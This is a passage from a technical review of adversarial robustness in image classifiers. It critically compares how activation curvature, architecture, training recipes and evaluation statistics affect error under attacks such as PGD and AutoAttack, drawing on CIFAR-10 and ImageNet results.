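| ELU | 1.0 | 21.61 | 56.89 |
| Parametric Softplus, α = 28 | 7 | 13.35 | 45.43 |
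| Parametric SiLU, α = 14 | 7 | 12.76 | 45.21 |
| Third form, α = 7 | 7 | 13.92 | 45.51 |

The best member of the family has a robust error 3.1 points lower than GELU's and 3.4 points lower than ReLU's, and its clean error is also lower. The third form uses more than twice as much memory as Parametric Softplus, with no benefit.

Their explanation concerns how sharply the loss bends when training changes a weight. For a network with one hidden layer and squared loss, consider the weight that connects an input $x$ to a hidden unit. Let $z$ be the unit's input, $w$ its output weight, $f$ the network's output and $y$ the target. The second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is

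$$\big(w\,\sigma'(z)\,x\big)^2+(f-y)\,w\,\sigma''(z)\,x^2$$

These second derivatives form the diagonal of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. The second term multiplies the activation's second derivative by the prediction error $f-y$. If $x=w=1$, $\sigma'(z)=0.5$ and $f-y=0.5$, the second derivative of the loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 when $\sigma''(z)=0.5$, and 0.25 + 3.5 = 3.75 when $\sigma''(z)=7$. Adversarial training leaves larger prediction errors than ordinary training, so the second term should matter more there.

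Yu, Su and Zhu extended the formula to deeper networks and measured the root mean square of the diagonal entries on trained ResNet-18s. This value was lowest at curvatures between 4 and 10. Earlier work had linked flat minima, where the loss bends little, to better robust generalisation, so they concluded that this range works best because it gives the flattest minima.

### Testing the claim

The study used one run per setting, so small differences could be due to chance. The 3.1-point lead over GELU is probably real, because the three forms at curvature 7 agree to within 0.3 points and Gowal and colleagues' repeated runs on CIFAR-10 varied by about a quarter of a point. The exact edges of the range, 4 and 10, are less certain.

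The comparison with GELU is also unfair because Yu, Su and Zhu tuned the curvature of their own family but left every other activation at its standard setting, although other smooth activations can be adjusted the same way. GELU(cx)/c has c times the curvature of GELU, so c = 8.8 would raise GELU's curvature to 7. The study doesn't show whether a sharpened GELU would match the new family. ReLU can't be adjusted this way, since ReLU(cx)/c is the same as ReLU(x).

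Curvature does not predict the order of error among the standard functions. ELU has a higher curvature than GELU, and both are below 4, where error should fall as curvature rises, yet ELU's error is 8.6 points higher. The curvature of 0.362 given for Mish is also wrong, because its formula gives a second derivative of 0.64 at zero. Correcting it supports the study's claim, since Mish then falls between SiLU and GELU in both curvature and error, leaving ELU as the only exception. ELU curves only below zero, so shape probably matters as well as peak curvature.

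On ImageNet the order is reversed. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, error under attack rose with curvature, from SiLU (0.5) to ELU (1), Parametric Softplus (2.5) and ReLU. One possible reason is that they trained with a one-step attack, and a gentler bend keeps a single gradient accurate over a longer distance. The larger dataset may also contribute. Yu, Su and Zhu tested only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so their range may not apply to ImageNet.

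The Hessian argument also has gaps. The formula covers fully connected networks with squared loss, while the experiments used convolutional networks and other losses. It offers a reason why error rises at high curvature, but not why the measured Hessian entries grew at low curvature. Yu, Su and Zhu took those measurements on networks with ordinary training, which usually ends with almost no error on the training images. The formula gives curvature the least effect when that error is small. In the example above, reducing $f-y$ from 0.5 to 0.01 cuts the contribution of a curvature of 7 from 3.5 to 0.07.

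More fundamentally, curvature depends on the scale of the weights. Parametric SiLU equals SiLU(αx)/α, so an ordinary SiLU network can compute the same function if its weights absorb the factors of α. Changing α therefore affects only where training starts, how far each update moves the function, and what weight decay penalises, not what the network can represent. The 6.7-point gap between SiLU and parametric SiLU with α = 14 must come from these effects, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that smooth functions need different weight decay on the batch-normalisation scales. Rescaling also changes the Hessian without changing any predictions. If a weight becomes 14 times smaller and the network compensates, the second derivative with respect to that weight becomes 196 times larger. A small Hessian diagonal is therefore weak evidence that one activation function generalises better than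 another.

### An experiment that could decide

To choose between low and moderate curvature, a researcher could train the same network with SiLU, GELU and ELU, each rescaled to the same ten curvatures from 0.25 to 40, with ReLU as the baseline. Five runs per setting would make 150 runs, as many as in Yu, Su and Zhu's main sweep, plus five for ReLU. If single runs vary by about 0.23 points, a researcher could detect differences of roughly 0.3 points by averaging five. Yu and colleagues reported about 28 hours per adversarial training run on one graphics card, so the 155 runs would take about 180 days on one card, or under two weeks on sixteen.

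Each function would need its own search for weight decay and learning rate, with the same number of trials, which would add to the compute required. The researcher should choose the epoch using held-out images, but also report results from the last epoch, because low curvature looks better at that point. The researcher should measure the final error with AutoAttack. Another set of SiLU networks should start with batch-normalisation scales 14 times larger than usual. If these match parametric SiLU with α = 14, the gain comes from the starting scale, and researchers could get it without a new activation function.

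If moderate curvature is best in itself, all three functions should reach their lowest error at a peak curvature between 4 and 10. If low curvature is best, the lowest error should be near 0.5 even with early stopping. If the three functions reach their lowest error at different curvatures, peak curvature is the wrong quantity to tune. Repeating a smaller version of the experiment on ImageNet, with both one-step and multi-step training attacks, would show whether the reversed order there comes from the dataset or from the weak training attack.

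## Comparing whole architectures

Unlike two activation functions, two architectures usually differ in size and layout, and different teams have often trained them with different recipes and data. Any of these differences can change the error under attack by more than the architecture does.

### What else changes

In every row of the table except the last, the network's layers stay the same and something around them changes.

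| Change | Network | Test | Error (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 50.55 → 43.40 | Pang and colleagues |
| Batch size from 512 to 128, same learning rate | WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 49.83 → 43.40 | Pang and colleagues |
| Optimiser from AdamW to SGD | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 57.61 → 51.49 | Pang and colleagues |
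| Training attack from one step to ten | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Auto-PGD and a multi-target attack | 66.52 → 49.20 | Gowal and colleagues |
| Checkpoint from the last epoch to the best | CIFAR-10 network | PGD-10 | 51.4 → 43.2 | Rice and colleagues |
| TRADES to a recipe with 1 million generated images | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 48.21 → 38.34 | Peng and colleagues |
| Schedule from 100 to 200 epochs | ResNet-50, ImageNet | PGD-200 | 67.0 → 68.8 | Xie and colleagues |
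| Input from 224×224 to 380×380 pixels | ResNet-50, ImageNet | PGD-200 | 67.0 → 63.1 | Xie and colleagues |
| Twice as many filters per layer | WideResNet-34-10 to 34-20, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 47.81 → 46.74 | Pang and colleagues |

Doubling the width, the only change to the layers themselves, has the smallest effect.

A poor choice of weight decay is easy to miss because clean error barely changes with it. When Pang and colleagues raised it from 0.0001 to 0.0005, the PGD-10 error of the WideResNet-34-10 fell by 7.15 points, while its clean error stayed between 13.9% and 14.1%. Weight decay also affects which network has the lower PGD-10 error. At 0.0002, the WideResNet-34-20 has a higher error than the narrower network (48.61% against 47.92%), but at 0.0005 it has a lower one (42.43% against 43.40%). Under AutoAttack, the wider network has the lower error at every weight decay value, by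 0.3 to 1.2 points.

PGD error can be sensitive to small changes in weight decay. *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that its own architecture, DS-Net, had a PGD-20 error on CIFAR-10 of 45.86% at a weight decay of 0.0005, compared with 50.31% at 0.0004 and 47.33% at 0.0006.

Published defences use different training settings. Pang and colleagues listed 21 defences, all on CIFAR-10. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, and batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256. Comparing the errors of two architectures from different papers therefore compares training settings as much as architectures.

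Training every architecture with one recipe removes part of the problem. Pang and colleagues did this for six networks, and their AutoAttack errors ranged from 47.81% for the WideResNet-34-10 to 51.50% for DPN-26. This 3.7-point spread is smaller than the 5.8-point difference that weight decay alone made on the WideResNet-34-10. But a shared recipe can still favour the architecture it was developed on, so a fair comparison also needs some tuning for each network.

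### Scaling up on ImageNet

Larger networks usually do better under adversarial training. Xie and colleagues measured the improvement on ImageNet by training each network with a one-step attack and testing it with PGD-200 at ε = 4/255. ResNeXt is a variant of ResNet that splits its convolutions into parallel groups.

| Network | Error with ReLU (%) | Error with SiLU (%) | Gain from SiLU (points) |
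|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.0 | 57.7 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-152, three times deeper | 60.6 | 54.0 | 6.6 |
| ResNeXt-50-32x8d, four times wider | 63.3 | 54.9 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50, 380×380 input | 63.1 | 55.9 | 7.2 |
| ResNeXt-152-32x8d, 380×380 input | 53.7 | 48.8 | 4.9 |

Replacing ReLU with SiLU in ResNet-50 lowers its error by 9.3 points, while tripling the network's depth and keeping ReLU lowers it by 6.4. Scaling depth, width or resolution alone lowers the error less than switching to SiLU does. Scaling all three together lowers the ReLU network's error by 13.3 points, but takes far more computation. Xie and colleagues' conclusion that scaling up seems less effective than changing the activation function therefore holds for scaling one dimension at a time, but not all three together.

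SiLU's advantage also roughly halves from the smallest network to the largest. Comparing activation functions only on ResNet-50 would overstate how much the activation function matters on the networks that reach the lowest errors. The true gaps may be a little wider, since PGD missed more of ReLU's mistakes than of GELU's on ResNet-50.

Surprisingly, error fell with both activation functions when the images were larger. A 380×380 colour image has 433,200 input values, 2.9 times as many as a 224×224 one, and by the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, more input values let an attacker change the network's output more. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger images make the training attack stronger and also let the network represent more detail. Two ImageNet errors are therefore hard to compare if the networks used images of different sizes.

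EfficientNet is a family of networks, found through an automated search, that grow in depth, width and resolution together. With SiLU, error under PGD-200 fell from 62.4% for B0, the smallest member, to 43.0% for B7, and clean error fell from 34.9% to 20.2%. The larger EfficientNet-L1 reached 42.0% under attack. Xie and colleagues then changed its weight decay, regularisation, data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), schedule and choice of checkpoint all at once, and averaged its weights over training. These changes lowered the error under attack by only 0.6 points and the clean error by 1.7. The resulting 41.4% error under attack was 11.6 points below the previous best, from a ResNet-152 with Softplus. Xie and colleagues credit the activation function and the architecture, but the comparison doesn't separate their contributions.

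### Depth, width and the design of a block

Unlike scaling studies, which let computation grow, Huang and colleagues asked how best to use a fixed amount of it. They trained more than 1,200 residual networks, which are chains of blocks that each add their output to their input. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and tested with the fast gradient sign method, PGD-20, a 40-step C&W attack and AutoAttack, all at ε = 8/255. They repeated each experiment and averaged the results.

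Huang and colleagues studied networks with three stages, trying all 343 combinations of seven depths across the stages and all 512 combinations of eight widths. The rank correlation with accuracy under the C&W attack was 0.56 for total depth and 0.22 for total width. They call neither correlation substantial, although 0.56 suggests that deeper networks tend to be more robust. Networks with the same amount of computation still differed a lot in robustness. The best ones had fewer blocks and fewer filters in the last stage, where many designs put the most filters.

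The RobustResNet rule for dividing computation between depth and width compares the total number of blocks with the sum of the three width factors. WideResNet-28-10 has 12 blocks and width factors that add up to 30, so depth makes up 29% of the combined total. Error under attack was lowest when depth made up about 70% and rose quickly beyond that. The smallest design, RobustResNet-A1, has 35 blocks and width factors that add up to 15. It needs about as much computation per image as WideResNet-28-10 but has 19.2 million parameters instead of 36.5 million.

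The inside of the block matters too. In the basic block of a WideResNet, applying the activation function before each convolution was clearly better than applying it afterwards. Huang and colleagues then improved the block of a network with about 267 million parameters step by step, keeping its size and computation almost constant:

| Block | PGD-20 error (%) | C&W error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 43.22 | 45.48 |
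| Bottleneck, which narrows the data before its main convolution | 42.51 | 44.93 |
| Convolution split into parallel groups | 42.50 | 44.47 |
| Groups that also feed into one another | 40.52 | 43.06 |
| Modified squeeze-and-excitation | 39.52 | 42.22 |

Letting the groups feed into one another accounts for more than half of the PGD-20 gain. The standard deviations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 points, so the parallel groups give no measurable gain under PGD-20, while the gains from the last two steps are much larger than the noise.

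Peng and colleagues studied many of the same choices on ImageNet. They changed one part of a ReLU ResNet-50 at a time, trained each version with a fast one-step recipe and tested it with PGD-10 at three perturbation budgets. The stem is the group of layers at the start of the network that shrinks the image.

| Change | Clean error (%) | ε = 2/255 (%) | ε = 4/255 (%) | ε = 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
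| None | 43.95 | 57.19 | 69.41 | 87.38 |
| Shrink the image later in the stem | 42.92 | 54.81 | 66.92 | 85.50 |
| 96 filters in the stem instead of 64 | 42.71 | 55.45 | 67.94 | 86.26 |
| 32 filters in the stem | 44.11 | 58.36 | 70.27 | 86.75 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 42.17 | 54.91 | 67.36 | 85.99 |
| SiLU | 41.81 | 53.79 | 65.93 | 85.32 |
| Parametric SiLU | 43.62 | 55.10 | 66.24 | 84.60 |

The wider stem is worth using because it adds only about 0.01 million parameters. But the ranking depends on the perturbation budget. A narrower stem does worse than the original at 2/255 and 4/255 but better at 8/255, and parametric SiLU overtakes SiLU at 8/255. Every network misclassifies about 85% of the images at 8/255, so we can learn little from differences there about a network anyone would want to use.

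The two teams disagree about squeeze-and-excitation, a module that multiplies each channel by a number computed from the averages of all the channels. Huang and colleagues found that the standard version raised the C&W error by 0.55 points and helped only after they added a shortcut around the module. Peng and colleagues found that the standard version helps if its inner layer is not too narrow. On a WideResNet-22-10, it lowered the AutoAttack error by 0.5 to 0.8 points when the inner layer had 2 to 16 times fewer channels, and raised it when the inner layer had 32 or 64 times fewer. The results conflict at a factor of 16, which Huang and colleagues used for the standard version, but their network was about ten times larger and had different blocks, so the module's effect may depend on the network around it.

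### Do the rankings hold under AutoAttack?

For their main results, Huang and colleagues trained several CIFAR-10 networks with TRADES and averaged three runs of each. They resized the published designs AdvRush and RACL to match the computation of WideResNet-28-10.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | PGD-20 error (%) | AutoAttack error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACL | 32.5 | 44.02 | 48.63 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 | 44.10 | 48.34 |
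| AdvRush | 32.6 | 43.01 | 47.10 |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 | 41.26 | 45.58 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 43.22 | 47.20 |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 | 39.74 | 43.71 |

RobustResNet-A1 leads WideResNet-28-10 by 2.8 points under both attacks. It also beats WideResNet-70-16, which has 14 times as many parameters. RACL and WideResNet-28-10 rank in a different order under each attack, but the gaps between them are 0.08 and 0.29 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

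Peng and colleagues combined a wider stem that downsamples later, squeeze-and-excitation, SiLU, and a new allocation of depth and width. On CIFAR-10, this design had lower error than the original network under both PGD-20 and AutoAttack in all 14 settings they tested, which varied in network size and training method. On ImageNet, the full design also had lower error than ResNet-50 under AutoAttack, but the order of the separate changes in the earlier table is based only on PGD-10.

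The size of the advantage varies more than its direction. For WideResNet-70-16 under AutoAttack, it was 1.94 points with standard adversarial training, 1.31 with a million generated images and 0.38 with 50 million. For WideResNet-28-10, it was 3.51 points with standard adversarial training and 0.31 with TRADES. A good architecture may partly make up for a weak training recipe.

Rankings of training methods depend more on the attack. On the original WideResNet-28-10, MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently, had a 1.3-point lower error than TRADES did under PGD-20 but a 1.5-point higher error under AutoAttack.

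### Taking a training recipe apart

A much larger reversal appears in *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025), which kept the architecture fixed and compared two ways of increasing the margin, the distance from an image to the decision boundary. Both add a loss term that penalises small margins. The simple method, by Elsayed and colleagues, estimates the distance from a single gradient. The complex one, DyART, searches for the nearest boundary point with the FAB attack, penalises the smallest margins most, and calculates more accurately how a change in the weights would move the boundary.

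Brooks and colleagues trained a VGG-16, which has no residual connections, on CIFAR-10. They started from the simple method, added parts of DyART and searched for suitable settings. They also added a burn-in, a period of ordinary training before the margin term takes effect. The table gives the version of each method with the lowest error under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean error (%) | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
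|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.76 | 100 | 100 |
| Simple margin loss | 12.65 | 85.71 | 100 |
| With burn-in | 13.56 | 72.36 | 100 |
| With burn-in and exponential penalty | 16.40 | 50.74 | 99.87 |
| With FAB distance | 14.76 | 94.60 | 100 |
| With FAB distance and smoothed boundary | 14.74 | 74.30 | 100 |
| DyART | 27.19 | 66.48 | 66.76 |

Under Auto-PGD alone, the simple loss with burn-in and an exponential penalty beats DyART by almost 16 points. Under AutoAttack, the model trained with the simple loss fails on nearly every image, and DyART leads by 33 points. DyART's results are similar under both attacks, so the simple loss's large drop suggests that it distorts the gradients of cross-entropy without moving the decision boundary far enough.

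Brooks and colleagues conclude that the burn-in and the exponential penalty effectively increase robustness. Their AutoAttack results do not support this, since no variant of the simple loss gained more than 0.13 points. They credit DyART's success to its more accurate gradients for the weights, which is plausible, but they never tested the effect of adding only those gradients. Because DyART differs from each variant in several ways, the study narrows down the possible causes of its success but does not isolate one.

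Networks trained with DyART can also differ widely in error. RobustBench lists a DyART-trained WideResNet-28-10 at 36.11% error under AutoAttack, 30.7 points below the VGG-16. The WideResNet was trained with 10 million generated images and weight averaging, both of which Brooks and colleagues left out. Because the architecture, data and averaging all changed together, we can't tell from these two results how much each contributed to the difference.

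### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other one. Several early studies reported that transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks. Bai and colleagues objected that these studies had compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, to a transformer with about 86 million, or had trained the two kinds of network differently. They instead compared ResNet-50 to DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, and trained both for 100 epochs. With ordinary training, the clean error was 23.1% for ResNet-50 and 23.2% for DeiT-S.

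Without adversarial training, at a tiny budget of 0.001 (about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image), the transformer had a lower AutoAttack error than ResNet-50, 77.9% against 82.2%. At the usual budget of 4/255, both networks misclassified every image.

Adversarial training made it harder to define equal treatment for DeiT-S and ResNet-50. DeiT-S normally trains with strong data augmentation, but when Bai and colleagues combined this with attacked images, training collapsed and the error under PGD-5 was about 96%. Introducing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs reduced the error to about 56%. ResNet-50 collapsed when trained with DeiT-S's optimiser and became unstable with DeiT-S's augmentation. Bai and colleagues therefore kept each network's own optimiser and augmentation, and changed only ResNet-50's activation function, to the GELU used in DeiT-S. With this change,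 the two networks performed equally under AutoAttack.

They also trained DeiT-S with ResNet-50's recipe. Its PGD-100 error rose from 59.7% to 68.1%, and its clean error from 33.5% to 40.1%. The result of the contest therefore depends on what the researcher holds equal:

| DeiT-S recipe | ResNet-50 activation | DeiT-S error, PGD-100 (%) | ResNet-50 error, PGD-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | ReLU | 59.7 | 67.7 |
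| Its own | GELU | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| ResNet-50's | ReLU | 68.1 | 67.7 |
| ResNet-50's | GELU | 68.1 | 59.7 |

The transformer is eight points better in one comparison, tied in two and eight points worse in another. The second row is the fairest comparison because each network has a recipe that suits it.

Comparisons can be very misleading when every architecture is trained with the same recipe. Peng and colleagues trained 21 published networks on ImageNet with the same fast one-step method. PGD-10 error was 69.6% for ResNet-50, 81.5% for Swin-T, a transformer, and 89.5% for ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with design ideas borrowed from transformers. Peng and colleagues attribute the failures of Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T to differences in optimiser, learning rate and augmentation. A different team trained ConvNeXt-T with a recipe designed for it and reached 58.4% error under AutoAttack, a stronger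 test.

They also collected AutoAttack results on ImageNet for networks that were each trained with a suitable recipe. The networks whose names begin with "Ra" are their own redesigns.

| Network | Kind | Parameters (millions) | AutoAttack error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | Transformer | 26 | 58.22 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 29 | 58.40 |
| Ra ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 26 | 55.86 |
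| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86 | 65.38 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 88 | 61.39 |
| XCiT-L12 | Transformer | 104 | 52.40 |
| Ra WideResNet-101-2 | Convolutional | 104 | 51.06 |

The three large transformers differ from one another by up to 13 points, while the best transformer and the best convolutional network differ by 1.3. These results give no reason to think that either kind is inherently more robust to small changes in pixel values.

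Architectures may compare differently on other kinds of robustness. Bai and colleagues tested normally trained networks with an attack that pastes textured patches over at most a tenth of the image. The error was 80.3% for ResNet-50 and 52.3% for the transformer DeiT-S, but training ResNet-50 with two of the transformer's augmentations lowered its error to 47.6%. The transformer still did better on unusual photographs, corrupted images and images with altered textures, and Bai and colleagues attribute most of that advantage to its architecture.

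### The state of the leaderboards

As of April 2026, RobustBench lists 99 CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, none from a paper published after 2024. The table shows some of the leading entries and a few others that help interpret them.

| Network | Extra training images | Clean error (%) | AutoAttack error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 6.32 | 26.29 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million generated | 6.89 | 28.41 |
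| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 6.73 | 28.93 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 6.75 | 29.31 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million generated | 7.84 | 32.27 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million generated | 12.65 | 41.37 |
| XCiT-L12 | Other extra data | 8.27 | 42.42 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | None | 14.34 | 42.39 |

WideResNet-94-16 ranks first on RobustBench. The version with MeanSparse has a lower AutoAttack error but ranks second, because RobustBench orders networks by the highest error any known attack has caused.

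The best recent ImageNet figures come from *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, which tested leading networks in 2026 on 5,000 validation images at ε = 4/255. A network by Xu and colleagues had an error of 41.7% and the ConvNeXt-L with MeanSparse had 41.5%, a difference of ten images. The attack was a shortened AutoAttack, which probably underestimates the MeanSparse network's error. A new final layer lowered the two errors to 39.4% and 39.5% respectively, and that of the best CIFAR-10 network from 25.9% to 23.6%.

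Those last gains are hard to compare with the rest of the leaderboard. The new layer classifies an image by its distance to class averages, which it computes partly from the other images in the same batch. An image's predicted class can therefore depend on which other images are in the batch, whereas the usual definition of error under attack considers each image alone. The paper also acknowledges that the layer masks gradients. To get round this, the evaluation attacks substitute versions of the network, so the measured error depends on how good the substitutes are.

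A leaderboard shows what people have achieved with an architecture, but seldom why. WideResNet-28-10 with its original activation function appears 21 times on the CIFAR-10 list, with errors from 32.27% to 100%. Even without the five weakest entries, the range is 12.8 points. A PreActResNet-18 (about 11 million parameters) trained with 100 million generated images has a lower error than the best WideResNet-70-16 (267 million parameters) trained without extra data. The 16-point gap between XCiT-L12 and the leader is likewise not evidence against transformers, because no transformer on the list was trained on hundreds of millions of generated images.

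Pairs of entries trained on the same data are more useful. RaWideResNet-70-16 and WideResNet-70-16 have the same number of parameters, and both were trained with 50 million generated images. The redesigned network, RaWideResNet-70-16, makes 38 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, which is a small gain when each network was trained only once. Under PGD-20, Peng and colleagues measured a gap of 139 images. WideResNet-94-16 and WideResNet-82-8 come from the same team and were each trained with 300 million generated images. WideResNet-94-16 has roughly five times as many weights, and its error is 2.1 points lower.

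RobustBench also distributes more than 80 trained networks, so researchers can run a new attack on all of them under identical conditions. But the networks were trained differently, so ranking the architectures themselves would require retraining each one on the same images with the same amount of computation, and tuning the weight decay separately for each.

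## A worked comparison of two activation functions

A comparison between two networks can go wrong even when they differ only in their activation function. The figures in this example are invented. A researcher trains one ResNet-18 with function A and another with function B on CIFAR-10, then tests both on all 10,000 test images using a PGD attack with ε = 8/255, a step size of 2/255, one random start and the cross-entropy loss. An image counts as an error if the network misclassifies it at any step.

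| Function | Clean error (%) | PGD-10 (%) | PGD-30 (%) | PGD-50 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15.0 | 48.0 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 52.0 |
| B | 14.0 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 57.0 |

### Reading the columns

The network with B misclassifies 100 fewer clean images than the network with A, and 400 fewer under PGD-10. B's lead falls to 1.5 points at 30 steps, and at 50 steps B is 0.9 points behind. B loses about 2.5 points relative to A with every 20 extra steps, so a researcher who stopped at 10 steps would recommend B even though A has the lower error at 50.

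A's error has almost levelled off, rising 1.5 points between 10 and 30 steps and 0.2 between 30 and 50. B's error rises 4.0 points and then 2.6 over the same intervals, probably because its gradients keep changing direction and the attack wastes many of its steps. The step size is large enough, since eight steps of 2/255 take a pixel value across its whole allowed range. If every further 20 steps added 65% of the previous gain, as the last 20 did, B's error would level off near 55.4%. The 50.6% in the table is a valid lower bound on B's robust error, but it mainly reflects the attack's 50-step limit.

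B's error would probably keep rising if the researcher doubled the steps to 100. Carlini and colleagues point out that almost no realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so the researcher has no good reason to stop at 50.

AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as the standard tool of RobustBench, finds another 230 mistakes on A and 640 on B. Some gap is normal. For example, de Jorge and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 with N-FGSM, their one-step method that first adds strong noise to the image. The network's error was 51.88% under PGD-50 with ten restarts and 55.64% under AutoAttack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), another one-step method had errors of 48.69% and 57.57%, a gap of 8.9 points. B's gap of 6.4 points confirms that PGD-50 underestimated B's error, by 4.1 points more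 than it underestimated A's. Given the gaps in these other results, it does not prove that B masks its gradients.

The AutoAttack figures are also lower bounds, but a better attack would reverse the ranking only if it found over 500 more new mistakes on A than on B. That is unlikely because A's PGD curve is flat and B's is not.

B still has the lower clean error. The two networks make the same number of mistakes overall if an attacker alters one image in six, and B makes fewer if attacks are rarer.

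### Sampling error

The 10,000 test images are a sample of all the pictures the network might face, and another sample would give a slightly different error. If the true error is $p$ and the test has $n$ images, the standard error of the measurement is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Near an error of 50%, this gives:

| Test images | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 |
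| 10,000 | 0.5 | ±1.0 |
| 50,000 | 0.22 | ±0.4 |

Attacks on ImageNet take a lot of computation, so researchers often test on a small subset of the validation images. Croce and Hein measured an AutoAttack error of 72.4% for one ImageNet network on 1,000 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 69.6% to 75.2%. That was precise enough to show that the error was higher than the 66.6% reported in the original paper, but it would not be enough to separate two activation functions whose errors differ by one point.

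Testing on more images reduces only the sampling error. With 50,000 images, the researcher would be even more confident that B beats A at 10 steps, but would still be wrong about which network is more robust.

### A paired test

The simplest test of the difference treats the two errors as if they came from separate sets of images. At 50 steps the errors are 49.7% and 50.6%, and under that assumption the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points. The gap of 0.9 points is 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

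But A and B face the same 10,000 images. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends McNemar's test instead, which uses only the images on which exactly one of the two networks is wrong. Suppose the PGD-50 results divide up as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 4,470 | 560 |
| A wrong | 470 | 4,500 |

The networks disagree on 1,030 images. If they were equally good under this attack, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and B would be the wrong one about 515 times, give or take 16. It is wrong 560 times, which is 2.8 standard deviations too many. In the usual form of the test, where $b$ and $c$ are the two counts of disagreements,

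$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(560-470)^2}{1030}=7.9$$

Chance would produce a χ² this large about once in 200 comparisons. That frequency depends on how many mistakes the networks share as well as on their total errors. With the same totals but only 3,500 shared mistakes, the disagreements would be 1,470 and 1,560, χ² would fall to 2.7, and chance would produce a value that large about one time in ten. Others can run the test only if the researcher publishes the result for every image.

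Under AutoAttack, A makes 5,200 mistakes and B makes 5,700. Even if their mistakes overlap as little as those totals allow, χ² is 27, and a value at least that large would occur by chance less than once in a million comparisons.

The same test can also strongly support a false conclusion. Suppose that at 10 steps, only A is wrong on 700 images and only B is wrong on 300. Then χ² is 160, which leaves no doubt that B makes fewer mistakes under this 10-step attack. But the test cannot detect that the attack was too short.

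### Variation between training runs

McNemar's test compares two particular trained networks. Retraining them with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the images, will change both errors. Several studies have measured this variation. De Jorge and colleagues repeated their main experiments with three seeds. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) lists five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others, with errors under PGD from 77.48% to 77.88%. For attacks that change only a few pixels, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.7 points over three runs.

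| Study | Network and data | Training attack | ε | Test attack | Error, mean ± standard deviation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Jorge and colleagues | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 8/255 | PGD-50, 10 restarts | 48.67 ± 0.31 |
| de Jorge and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 8/255 | PGD-50, 10 restarts | 47.42 ± 0.20 |
| de Jorge and colleagues | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | N-FGSM | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 55.64 ± 0.26 |
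| *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* | ResNet-18, uneven CIFAR-100 | Its own method | not compared here | PGD | 77.69 ± 0.15 |
| *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | N-FGSM | 12/255 | AutoAttack | 69.83 ± 1.16 |
| de Jorge and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | One-step, no noise | 6/255 | PGD-50, 10 restarts | 61.31 ± 26.54 |

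The last row shows the effect of occasional collapse during training. One-step training can suddenly leave a network with no resistance to multi-step attacks. Two runs ending near 42% error and a third near 100% would produce the 26.5-point spread. A researcher could learn very little from a single run of such a method.

For stable multi-step training, 0.3 points is a reasonable guess for the standard deviation between training runs, so the difference between one run of A and one run of B has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The 5-point AutoAttack gap is about twelve times as large, so retraining would not reverse it. The 0.9-point gap at 50 steps is only about twice as large. The paired test found a clear difference between these two networks, but another pair of runs could plausibly give a tie.

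A few extra runs help less than one might expect, because the researcher must also estimate the spread from those runs. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared versions of an image classifier over three seeds, without any attack. Two versions differed by 0.03 points on average, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 1.8 points worse to 1.7 points better. If A and B each have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, three runs of each would give an interval of about ±0.7 points, and five runs about ±0.4.

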